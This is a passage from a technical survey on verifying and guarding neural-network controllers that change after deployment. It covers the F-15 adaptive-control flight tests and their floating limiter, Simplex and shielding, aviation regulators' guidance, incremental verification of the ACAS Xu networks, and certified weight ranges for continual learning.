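The proof also depends on strong assumptions: the disturbance has the form θb with a constant θ, the correction acts immediately, and the control surfaces can deliver whatever the controller commands. If the network can only approximate the disturbance, a damping term such as L can still keep the error within some range, but the proof no longer shows that it shrinks to zero.

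The F-15 did not meet all of these assumptions. Burken and colleagues warn that on the real aircraft, which has delays, learning too fast can make the controller unstable. The simplified proof does not show this risk, because in it, raising G to speed up learning always tightens the limit on the error. A bounded error can also be too large for a pilot. Pilot B's oscillation was small enough to stay inside a dead zone but still received a rating of 7.

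An accident four decades earlier shows why the limits of the control surfaces matter. One of the three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft had an adaptive controller that adjusted how strongly the surfaces responded to errors. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* recounts that on 15 November 1967, this aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of a spin into an inverted dive. The adaptive controller then began to drive the surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, died.

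The oscillation began after the spin, so it did not cause the spin, but it came when Adams needed the controls to recover. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the accident as the only fatal one involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the circumstances of the accident and used later stability theory to design an adaptive controller with a proof of stability.

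### Limits, monitors and reversion

The F-15 engineers needed safeguards beyond their stability proof, which could not cover a fault in the computer that ran the networks. That computer had no duplicate, although the main flight control system had four redundant channels. According to *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009), the main concern was a "hardover", in which a faulty network suddenly commands a surface to move as far as it can and holds it there. The engineers put the safety monitors in the redundant flight computers, where a fault in the learning computer could not disable them.

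The first monitor compared the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and acceleration with fixed limits, and returned control to the conventional system if any value went outside them. In simulations, it acted too late or not at all. When the engineers introduced a hardover in pitch, the monitor switched the networks off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test of roll, the monitor never acted because sideways acceleration did not reach its limit.

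The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which monitors the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It allows commands to change at full speed inside a moving window. The window drifts slowly towards the current command, so the network can still make a large correction gradually. If a command keeps moving in one direction and reaches the edge of the window, the following happens:

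1. The limiter slows the command to the speed of the window.
2. It signals the network to stop learning.
3. If the command stays at the edge for too long, the conventional system takes over. The allowance is 0.1 seconds for pitch and 0.25 seconds for roll and yaw.

The limiter also switches the networks off at fixed outer limits. In the simulated pitch hardover, it kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

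Larson and colleagues tested the limiter by introducing hardovers at half-second intervals throughout simulated manoeuvres, which gave 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They did not fly a test if any of its runs put more than 80 percent of the design load on any part of the aircraft, unless they traced the excess to the simulated pilot's inputs and a new simulation with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage would have exceeded 200 percent of its design load without the limiter, but stayed well below 80 percent with it.

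These results concern sudden faults. The limiter was not designed to assess handling, and Pilot B's oscillation occurred while the limiter was running. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the limiter also disengaged the system a few times during aggressive flying when nothing had failed, though not in normal use.

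Another NASA team tried to measure how reliable the network's output was at each moment. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann calculate an error bar around the output from the statistical uncertainty in the weights. When Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure, the error bar widened sharply, then narrowed as the network adapted. A monitor could use a wide error bar as a warning, but a narrow one shows only that the network has settled on a correction, which could still cause pilot-induced oscillation. On the F-15, the conventional system took over when a measurement or command crossed a limit, not because of a low confidence score.

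### The Simplex architecture

The F-15's safety system has the same three parts as Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s: an unverified controller that normally runs the system, a verified backup, and a rule for switching between them. Simplex adds a proof that the rule always switches in time.

A drone, for example, might have to stay above 100 metres. Its designers first verify a backup controller that can accelerate the drone upwards at 5 metres per second squared. They then work out the recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the drone safe indefinitely. If the drone is descending at 20 metres per second, the backup needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop the descent, so any height of at least 140 metres is recoverable at that speed.

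The switching rule must account for what could happen before its next check. Suppose it checks the drone every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the learning controller could accelerate the drone downwards at up to 5 metres per second squared. The drone would fall about 2 metres and reach 20.5 metres per second, after which the backup would need 42 metres. The rule therefore lets the learning controller continue only if the drone is at least about 144 metres up, and otherwise switches to the backup.

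The proof is by induction. The drone starts in a recoverable state. If the rule allows the learning controller to act, the drone will still be recoverable at the next check. If the backup acts instead, the drone also stays recoverable, because the designers have verified that the backup can keep it safe. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the drone never falls below 100 metres.

This proof does not use the learning controller's weights. It covers the worst command the controller could give, so the guarantee holds even if learning replaces every weight or makes the commands random. Re-verification is necessary only when the drone, its environment, the backup or the switching rule changes.

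Shielding, a related method from reinforcement learning, works on individual actions. The shield uses a model of the environment to find the actions that keep the system within a safe set of states, and it blocks or replaces any other action. The learner chooses among the safe actions. Shielding still works when the learner changes, for the same reason Simplex does, and both methods depend on their models being correct.

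Suppose damage reduces the drone's upward acceleration to 4 metres per second squared. The backup now needs 50 metres to stop a descent of 20 metres per second. If it takes over at 144 metres, the drone sinks to 94 metres and breaks the limit, even though the switching rule worked as designed. The designers could have assumed the lower acceleration from the start, but the learning controller would have to hand over control at about 155 metres even when nothing was wrong. Faulty sensors can also make the rule fail, as can a gust stronger than the model allows for, which might leave the drone in a state where no command can save it.

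Guarding a system like the F-15's is particularly difficult because a guard needs a model that is still accurate after damage, and the F-15's networks were there to handle damage that made the aircraft's model wrong. The engineers tuned the floating limiter in a simulator, so their evidence covers only the failures they simulated.

The tests also put the backup in easier conditions than real damage would. The stabilator worked normally whenever the software released it, and switching to the conventional system returned the pilot to the baseline aircraft. After a real jam, the stabilator would stay stuck, and the conventional system would have to control the damaged aircraft that the networks were meant to help fly.

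### When a guard hides a failing learner

A guard that works well can make a deteriorating learner look safe. If the learner proposes more and more dangerous commands and the guard blocks them all, no accidents are recorded. Operators may then keep a controller they would otherwise have withdrawn. The system now depends entirely on the guard, and an error in the guard's model could cause an accident that a better learner would have avoided. Learning can make this worse, because a learner that sees only the results of the guard's corrections gets no sign that its own commands were bad.

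Developers should record every intervention and treat a rising rate as a fault in the learner. They can also penalise the learner for each intervention during training, or freeze its weights after too many. The F-15 had some of these safeguards. Its limiter signalled a network to stop learning when the network's command stayed at the edge of the window. It also sent warnings to the control room, where engineers could watch the weights change.

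Counting the guard's interventions reveals only decay that the guard can detect. An aircraft can become harder to fly as its controller learns, even if the controller never reaches a limit, and a count of zero would not have revealed the cause of Pilot B's oscillation. Operators therefore also need to measure how well the learner does its job, as the NASA pilots did with their ratings. These measurements cannot replace the guard, since they may reveal a problem only after it has affected a flight.

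### What aviation regulators accept

Current guidance in Europe and the United States focuses on models that developers train and then freeze. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper sets objectives for models that stop changing once the agency has approved them, and does not cover learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, which builds on this guidance.

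The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, separating "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It treats their safety assurance as separate problems and plans to proceed in steps, starting with learned AI. The roadmap sets a direction for future work but does not give manufacturers an approved method for certifying a controller that learns in flight.

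Manufacturers can still improve a frozen model by collecting data in service, retraining it on the ground and seeking approval for the new version. This avoids changes in flight, but each version needs new evidence, whereas medical regulators can approve some planned changes in advance. Retraining on the ground also gives up the F-15 project's goal of adapting during a flight to failures such as a jammed stabilator.

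## A collision-avoidance network checked again after each change

A manufacturer that retrains a frozen model on the ground needs new safety evidence for every version. If the model is a small neural network, a verification tool can provide it as a complete proof. Since 2020, several research groups have tried to make the second proof take less work than the first by reusing parts of the first. A standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

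### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about 3 megabytes. The system chooses among the networks according to its previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will be close in height.

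Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Researchers check the networks against ten standard properties, which Katz and colleagues set out when they introduced Reluplex. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when all of the following are true:

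- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- It is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of the exact opposite of the drone's.
- The drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

At those speeds the gap closes in less than a second. A network that failed this check would be plainly defective, but passing doesn't rule out bad advice ten seconds earlier. To prove that the aircraft never collide, engineers would also need to model how both move over a long series of decisions.

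The ACAS Xu networks do not learn in flight, but engineers may change them, for example by storing the weights less precisely so they fit on a smaller computer.

### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers for neural networks use branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the network's output over the whole input region. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the region and bounds the output over each piece. It repeats this until it has proved the property for every piece or found an input that violates it.

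The following network is based on an example in Wei and Liu (2021), *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. It has one input x, which lies between −5 and 3, and two ReLUs:

y = max(0, −2x) + max(0, x)

The property is that y never exceeds 12. Over the whole region, the first ReLU ranges from 0 to 10 and the second from 0 to 3, so a quick calculation puts y at no more than 13. That bound is too high to prove the property. It doesn't show a violation either, because the first ReLU reaches 10 only at x = −5 and the second reaches 3 only at x = 3.

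The verifier therefore splits the region in the middle, at x = −1:

| Region | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 3 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 | 13 |
| −5 to −1 | 2 to 10 | 0 | 10 |
| −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | 5 |

Both halves stay below 12, so the property holds, and the proof took three bounding calculations. The record of the splits is a tree whose root is the whole region and whose leaves are the pieces for which the verifier proved the property.

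Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu because it has only five. A small colour image has 3,072, and halving them one at a time would take far too long. Verifiers for image classifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, checking one case where the unit is active and another where it is inactive. In the example, the first ReLU is active when x is negative, and y is then at most 10. Otherwise it is inactive, and y is at most 3. The method is complete because it can split on every ReLU if necessary. With n ReLUs, that could mean checking all 2ⁿ combinations of states, so the time a proof takes depends largely on which unit the verifier splits first.

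### Reusing the tree of splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that reuses the tree from the old network's proof to check the updated network. Suppose an update changes the first weight in the example from −2 to −2.1. A verifier starting from scratch would again try the whole region, fail, split it and try both halves. IVAN can go straight to the two halves, which are the leaves of the saved tree, so it needs two calculations instead of three. The new upper bounds are 10.5 and 5.1, so the property still holds.

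IVAN also learns from the old proof which splits were worth making. It measures the gain from a split by how much the bound improved in whichever of the two pieces improved less. If a verifier halves the range of an input that barely affects the output, both pieces have almost the same bound as before, and the split has doubled the work for nothing. IVAN uses the gains in two ways:

1. It reorders future splits. The score for splitting on a unit becomes α × (the verifier's usual estimate) + (1 − α) × (the average gain in the old proof − θ), where α sets how much to trust the usual estimate and θ is the gain a split needs to count as useful.
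2. It prunes the old tree. Where a split gained no more than θ, IVAN removes it, keeps the further splits from one of its two sides and discards the other side's.

Ugare and colleagues illustrate this with a network of four ReLUs. Proving the property from scratch takes nine bounding calculations before an update and nine after it. Reusing the whole tree takes five, as does starting again with a better order of splits. The pruned tree has three leaves, all of which pass.

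Pruning cannot cause IVAN to verify an unsafe network. The remaining leaves still cover the whole input region, and IVAN calculates a fresh bound for each of them using the new weights. It uses the old proof only as a guide to where to split. Poor splits slow the check, but IVAN can keep splitting until it has an answer, so the check remains sound and complete.

### How much time IVAN saved

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on the ACAS Xu networks and on five image classifiers with between 512 and 9,508 units. The classifiers recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset or objects from the CIFAR-10 dataset. In the main tests, the researchers updated the networks by quantisation, which stores each weight as a 16-bit or 8-bit integer. They also tested the image classifiers after changing every weight at random by 2, 5 or 10 percent. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than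 the same kind of verifier starting from scratch. A number below 1 means IVAN was slower.

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 9.5 | 3.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
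| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The geometric mean speedup after quantisation was 3.8 for ACAS Xu and 2.4 for the image classifiers. The largest speedup was 43, on a property of the fully connected MNIST network. The old tree for that property had 345 nodes, and after pruning IVAN needed only 14 bounding calculations, which cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On the same network, 83 easier properties gained little or nothing, but they took only 16 seconds in total. IVAN saves most on the properties that take longest to prove, which are the ones a developer would most want to avoid proving again.

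The gains shrink as the update grows. When every weight changed by 10 percent, IVAN was slower than starting from scratch on four of the five classifiers, and took about 75 percent longer on one of them. The small example shows how this can happen. If an update halves the second weight, so that the network computes max(0, −2x) + max(0, 0.5x), the first quick bound over the whole region is 11.5, so a fresh verifier would finish after one calculation. A verifier that starts from the old leaves needs two.

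The updates in these tests came from quantisation and random noise, not from learning. Ugare and colleagues argue that even a 2 percent change to every weight disturbs a network more than fine-tuning usually does, which suggests that IVAN would also help after modest retraining. However, training changes weights in particular directions, and a small change in certain directions can affect behaviour more than random noise of the same size.

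They also tried a simpler approach, giving a commercial optimisation program the old solution as its starting point. It produced no significant speedup.

### When an old proof carries over

For one kind of update, Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree will work without further splitting. If only the weights of the last layer change, the tree still proves the property as long as

size of the change ≤ slack / (largest possible size of the last layer's input)

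For a property about a single output, the slack is the distance between the safety limit and the worst bound in the old proof. Sizes are Euclidean norms, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

In the example, the last layer adds the two ReLUs, each with a weight of 1. The worst bound is 10 and the limit is 12, so the slack is 2. The last layer's input is largest at x = −5, where the ReLUs output the vector (10, 0), which has size 10. The last layer's weights can therefore change by up to 2/10 = 0.2. Raising the first weight to 1.2 gives a maximum of exactly 12, and raising it to 1.25 gives 12.5, which violates the property.

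Ugare and colleagues do not give a similar limit for changes to earlier layers. In those cases, IVAN has to check whether the old leaves still prove the property. Suppose an update changes the second ReLU from max(0, x) to max(0, 3.5x). The bound for the right half of the region rises to 2 + 10.5 = 12.5, which is too high, although y never exceeds 10.5. One more split, at x = 1, gives bounds of 5.5 and 10.5 and completes the proof. Starting from the old tree still saves one calculation out of five.

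Cheng and Yan reuse more of the old proof. They treat the sets of values it stored for each layer as established facts, so they need conditions under which those facts remain true. They start with a proof that the old network's outputs are safe for every input in a set D, and ask whether the new network's outputs are safe for every input in D and in an added set Δ. They call this problem, in which both the network and the inputs can change, "safety verification between two versions". If only the inputs change, they call it safety verification under domain change.

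A network whose weights are frozen may need very little re-verification when its input range widens. One of Cheng and Yan's conditions uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the old proof puts the output between 1 and 8, and the safe range is −10 to 10. If the constant is 100 and every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 100 × 0.02 = 2. It therefore stays between −1 and 10, and the property holds without new analysis of the network. If the weights change, the old Lipschitz constant may no longer be valid.

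If an updated layer produces values outside its stored set, Cheng and Yan enlarge that set and follow it forward through the network. This repairs the proof if the values fit inside the stored set for some later layer. If they never do, the verifier has to analyse the rest of the network in the ordinary way.

A failed layer check does not mean the new network is unsafe, because the stored sets are larger than necessary. IVAN avoids this ambiguity by recalculating every bound, but it has to analyse the whole network for each leaf instead of one layer at a time.

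### Checking while the network learns

Wei and Liu come closest to addressing the problem of a system that learns while it runs. They propose to verify the property at every time step before anything uses the network's output, and to stop and repair the network if the check fails. This is practical only if each check is fast, so they speed up the checks in three ways.

The verifier keeps the old splits, as IVAN does when it reuses a tree, and replaces each weight with a small interval. In the example, the weight −2 becomes any value between −2.1 and −1.9, and the bounds for the two halves become 10.5 and 5.1. Both are below 12, so the verifier can skip the calculation as long as the weight stays in that interval. The interval acts as a small certified region, which the verifier rebuilds whenever the weight leaves it. If only the last layer changes, the verifier reuses its stored results for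 the earlier layers and recalculates only the last one.

The main test used a network that predicts a person's movements from recent velocities, which a robot working beside people might need. The network had four layers, with 100 units in each hidden layer. It learned from its prediction errors through ordinary training over 100 time steps, and the largest change to a layer in one step was about 0.0005. The safety property required the predicted velocity and acceleration to stay within reasonable limits. In a separate test, the weights stayed fixed and the range of inputs grew slowly.

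| What changes | Time per step from scratch | Time per step with reuse | Share of inputs verified from scratch | Share verified with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | 11.2 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| All layers | 11.6 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 93.7% | 93.1% |
| Last layer only | 11.4 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 94.4% | 93.7% |

Wei and Liu report a speedup of up to 100 times, which comes from the last row. When all the layers were learning, the speedup was about 27 times. On an image classifier that was also being updated, it was about 10 times, and each check still took 7.8 seconds.

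The last two columns matter more than the speed. When the weights changed, the verifier left 6 or 7 percent of the input region undecided at an average step, so it did not prove the property. Starting from scratch left nearly as much undecided, so reuse was not the main cause. Wei and Liu's rule is that nobody should use a network's output until the verifier has covered the whole region. A full proof would need more splits and more time.

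Even a 0.12-second check is too slow for some learners. The F-15's networks changed their weights every 0.0125 seconds, so the verifier would finish one check roughly every ten updates. A robot that updates once a second could wait for each result. Faster learning also reduces the time saved, because the weights change more between checks.

### Reuse since 2023

IVAN's speedups are relative to verifiers that newer tools have since overtaken. On ACAS Xu, its baseline was a tool from 2019, so the 3.8x speedup there does not show that IVAN would beat a current verifier that starts from scratch.

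Later work on reuse partly addresses a different problem. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method for checking many questions about one fixed network. While checking the first question, the verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of unit states that cannot lead to a violation, and it skips them in later questions where they still apply. This could help when regulators revise a property or the range of inputs changes. It does not directly help after learning, because the conflicts were derived for the old weights. For changed networks, the paper cites IVAN, a successor called I-IVAN and several related methods.

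Reusing stored proofs does not always save time, even when the network has not changed. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are sets of values at a middle layer that a verifier has already proved lead to safe outputs. If the values for a new query fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the later layers. In a seven-layer network with templates after the second layer, each match saves at most five sevenths of the work. If 30 percent of queries match, the saving is at most about 21 percent, minus the time spent building and searching the templates.

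A template has to be large enough to match many questions but small enough that the property can still be proved. This is hard when different questions leave different ReLUs undecided between active and inactive. A template that covers all the questions must leave all of those units undecided, and each one loosens the final bound. Das and colleagues found that templates are very unlikely to help on some networks. Their tool, FastCert, tries a small sample of questions first and skips templates if they would not save time. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

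The same trade-off applies to Cheng and Yan's stored sets. A larger set is more likely to contain the values of an updated network, but a safety proof that relies on it is less likely to succeed.

Developers can also compare the two versions directly. Ugare and colleagues mention differential verification, which bounds how far the new network's output can differ from the old one's. If the old network's output never exceeds 10, the safety limit is 12, and the two outputs never differ by more than 2, then the new network also stays within the limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the standard format for verification problems, revised in 2026, can now describe properties that involve several networks, so developers can state a comparison between an old and a new version in a form that different tools can read.

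### What verifiers can handle now

ACAS Xu has become an easy test. The first four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found violations in the other 47. For networks of this size, a developer can now verify each new version from scratch, unless the updates come every few seconds.

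The field is also growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven teams submitted tools in 2026. Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 of the main track's problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and was one of three tools to solve every ACAS Xu problem.

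Results on other networks show that the number of parameters is only one source of difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predictors of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

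The image generators have far more parameters than the object classifiers, but they have only five inputs, and each problem confines those to small ranges. The classifiers are harder because every pixel can change at once. The contest also included 60 problems on classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify, and the best tool solved 38. The selection deliberately included many hard cases, so developers should not expect the same success rate on ordinary images.

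Language models are much harder to verify. They are transformers, a type of network whose units interact in more complicated ways than ReLUs. The contest's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The researchers who proposed them kept them small because transformers are so hard to verify, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The contest problems for these networks allow each pixel to change by no more than 1/255 of its range. A language model with 70 billion parameters is more than 900,000 times as large as either network.

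One set of contest problems concerns language. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting lists of numbers, and use a verifier to check whether the small network puts everything in the box in the same class. A proof of this covers only the small network, which is a small part of the system, and not the language model. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and retraining the language model could change the numbers for the same sentences even if the small network stays the same.

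Besides size, another obstacle is defining the property to verify. The ACAS Xu property gives a range for each of five measurements, so it is clear exactly which situations to cover and which advice to forbid. Nobody has written a comparable formula for "harmful advice" that covers every conversation a person might have with a chatbot. Without one, even a faster verifier could not prove that an updated chatbot is safe.

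## Classifiers and policies kept inside a certified range of weights

Instead of checking each new version of a network, a developer can prove in advance that every network within a range of weights has the property, and then keep all later training inside that range. For the single unit in the first section, finding such a range took one line of algebra. Since 2022, researchers have been extending the idea to networks with thousands of weights, mostly to preserve a network's performance on an old task while it learns a new one.

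### Penalties that slow forgetting

Training a network on new data can destroy what it learned from old data, because the same weights serve both. A common remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss on the new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old training, and θᵢ is its current value. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, with a stronger pull on more important weights.

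Suppose that moving a weight by d reduces the loss on the new data by gd and adds a spring-like penalty of λFd²/2. The total is lowest at d = g/(λF). If λF is 2, the weight moves by 0.5 when g is 1 and by 5 when g is 10. Since g depends on the new data, no fixed λ limits the movement in advance.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) points out that if a safety rule allows no violations, the agent must never forget the behaviour that satisfies it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, cites evidence that reducing forgetting does not reliably preserve safety. Stronger penalties for unsafe outcomes can make a robot less successful at its task.

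### What counts as a safe update

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit. They start with a score φ for how badly the network does on one case, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An update mechanism M takes the current weights θ and a new dataset D′, and returns a change to the weights. The mechanism is safe if, for every possible D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

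where E is the average over cases (x, y) from the old task and δ is the highest acceptable error rate.

The condition must hold for every D′, including data that is full of mistakes or that an attacker has chosen to do damage, so it cannot guarantee how well the updated network performs on the new task. Since D′ could be empty, the original network must also meet the limit. A mechanism that never changes the network satisfies the definition, so the definition alone does not give a useful method.

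To leave room for learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a certified region, which they call a locally invariant domain. They want the largest one, because enlarging a region never removes a solution it already contained. Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so they restrict the search to simple shapes, mainly boxes, in which each weight has its own minimum and maximum.

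### Interval bounds over weights

To certify a box, a program has to bound the error of infinitely many networks at once. Interval bound propagation does this by carrying ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The program replaces each weight with its range and computes a range for every unit in the first layer. It then uses those ranges as inputs to the second layer, and so on to the output.

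For example, a classifier with two weights computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Training ended at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. If each weight can move by up to r, the score can move by up to r(|x₁| + |x₂|). The table applies this bound to four cases from the old task.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Current score | Worst score in the box | Certified if |
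|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 − 3r | r < 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2r | r < 0.25 |
| (0, 3) | No | −1.5 | −1.5 + 3r | r < 0.5 |
| (1, 4) | No | −1 | −1 + 5r | r < 0.2 |

If the developer requires all four answers, r must stay below 0.2. If three are enough, r can be almost 0.25, and if two are enough, almost 0.5.

The bound is sound but pessimistic, because it takes the worst case separately for each example. At r = 0.4, it certifies only two correct answers, although every network in the box gets at least three right. Some networks get (1, 1) wrong and others get (1, 4) wrong, but none gets both wrong, since the first mistake requires w₂ to fall and the second requires it to rise.

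When there are several classes, the program counts an answer as right only if the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

### Searching for the largest box

The box can also have a different width for each weight. Suppose w₁ can move by up to r₁ and w₂ by up to r₂. Keeping all four answers unchanged requires r₁ + r₂ < 0.5 and r₁ + 4r₂ < 1. The box's area is greatest when r₁ is just below 1/3 and r₂ is just below 1/6.

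For larger networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a primal-dual search, which puts a price p on breaking the limit. The program works with the total

size of the box + p × (δ − bound on the error)

and alternates between two steps. In one, it moves the edges of the box to increase the total. In the other, it raises p if the bound on the error exceeds δ, and lowers p towards zero if there is room to spare. An oversized box becomes expensive and shrinks, and when the price drops the box can grow again.

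The search follows gradients, but accuracy has no useful gradient because each answer is either right or wrong. The program therefore searches using the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, then calculates a separate certificate from the actual accuracy. A poor search can produce a box that is small or that fails this final check, but it cannot cause a bad box to be certified.

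The forerunner of this method is InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) describe in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*. It gives each task a box of weights that lies inside the box for the previous task. For each new task, it trains the centre of the box, then takes the widest box that still fits inside the previous one and shrinks it until interval bounds guarantee a chosen share of the current accuracy. If the network gets 95.3 percent of the first task right and the developer sets the share at 95 percent, accuracy on that task cannot fall below about 90.5 percent.

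Wołczyk and colleagues tested InterContiNet on handwritten digits, which the network learned two at a time. When choosing among all ten digits, it classified 40.7 percent correctly, compared with 18.9 percent for elastic weight consolidation. Learning without forgetting, which trains the network to match its own earlier outputs, reached 49.4 percent but provides no guarantees.

InterContiNet accepts the first box that passes instead of searching for the largest. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that its boxes often collapsed to almost nothing. In a test with two digit tasks, their search took 13 seconds, compared with 52 for InterContiNet's. Training with their method took 43 seconds in total, compared with 15 for elastic weight consolidation.

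### Clipping and intersection

Once the developer has a box, enforcing it only requires clipping the weights after each training step, whatever data or algorithm produced the step. Clipping projects the weights onto the box by moving any weight outside its range to the nearest end of that range.

After the network has learned a second task, the developer computes a box for that task too and keeps the intersection. If w₁ can range from 0.81 to 1.19 for the first task and from 0.95 to 1.40 for the second, later training must keep it between 0.95 and 1.19. The intersection always contains the current weights, but every new task can shrink it, and eventually it may be too small for the network to learn anything new. A developer who has kept some old data can instead compute a new box around the current weights that meets the limits for all the tasks.

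### From a sample to future cases

The certificate covers a finite list of cases, but a safe update is defined by the average over all the cases the network might meet. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues account for the difference with the sampling correction from the first section. For 1,000 held-out cases at 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the error, so to guarantee that no more than 10 percent of future answers are wrong, the developer needs a box with a certified error of at most 6.1 percent on those cases.

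A single margin can cover every network in the box. For each of the 1,000 held-out cases, interval bound propagation gives the worst error that any network in the box could make. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of these worst errors is likely to be from the true average. No network in the box can have an average error above that true average, so the limit also applies to whichever of them later training selects.

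This argument fails if the search fitted the box to the same 1,000 cases, because Hoeffding's inequality needs a box that does not depend on the sample. A search that expands the box until the error reaches the limit can include weights that do well on the sample but fail on other cases. In the two-weight example, every network in the largest box gets all four cases right. Suppose a fifth case has inputs (1, 1.5) and the correct answer is "yes". The current network gives it a score of 0.25, but some networks in the box give it a score close to −0.33.

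The same thing happens when a developer tries many models on one test set. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated 100 candidate updates that were all slightly too harmful to release. They tested every candidate on the same cases and released one if any passed. With no correction for the number of candidates, they released a harmful update in 97.5 percent of trials. Testing each candidate at one hundredth of the allowed error probability reduced this to 3.0 percent.

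Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues specify held-out cases when they derive their correction, but their pseudocode uses one dataset both to train the network and to search for the box, and never certifies the box on fresh cases. A developer who followed it literally would have a proof about those cases, but could not add 3.9 points and claim a guarantee for future ones. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in InterContiNet, whose guarantees they computed on the training set.

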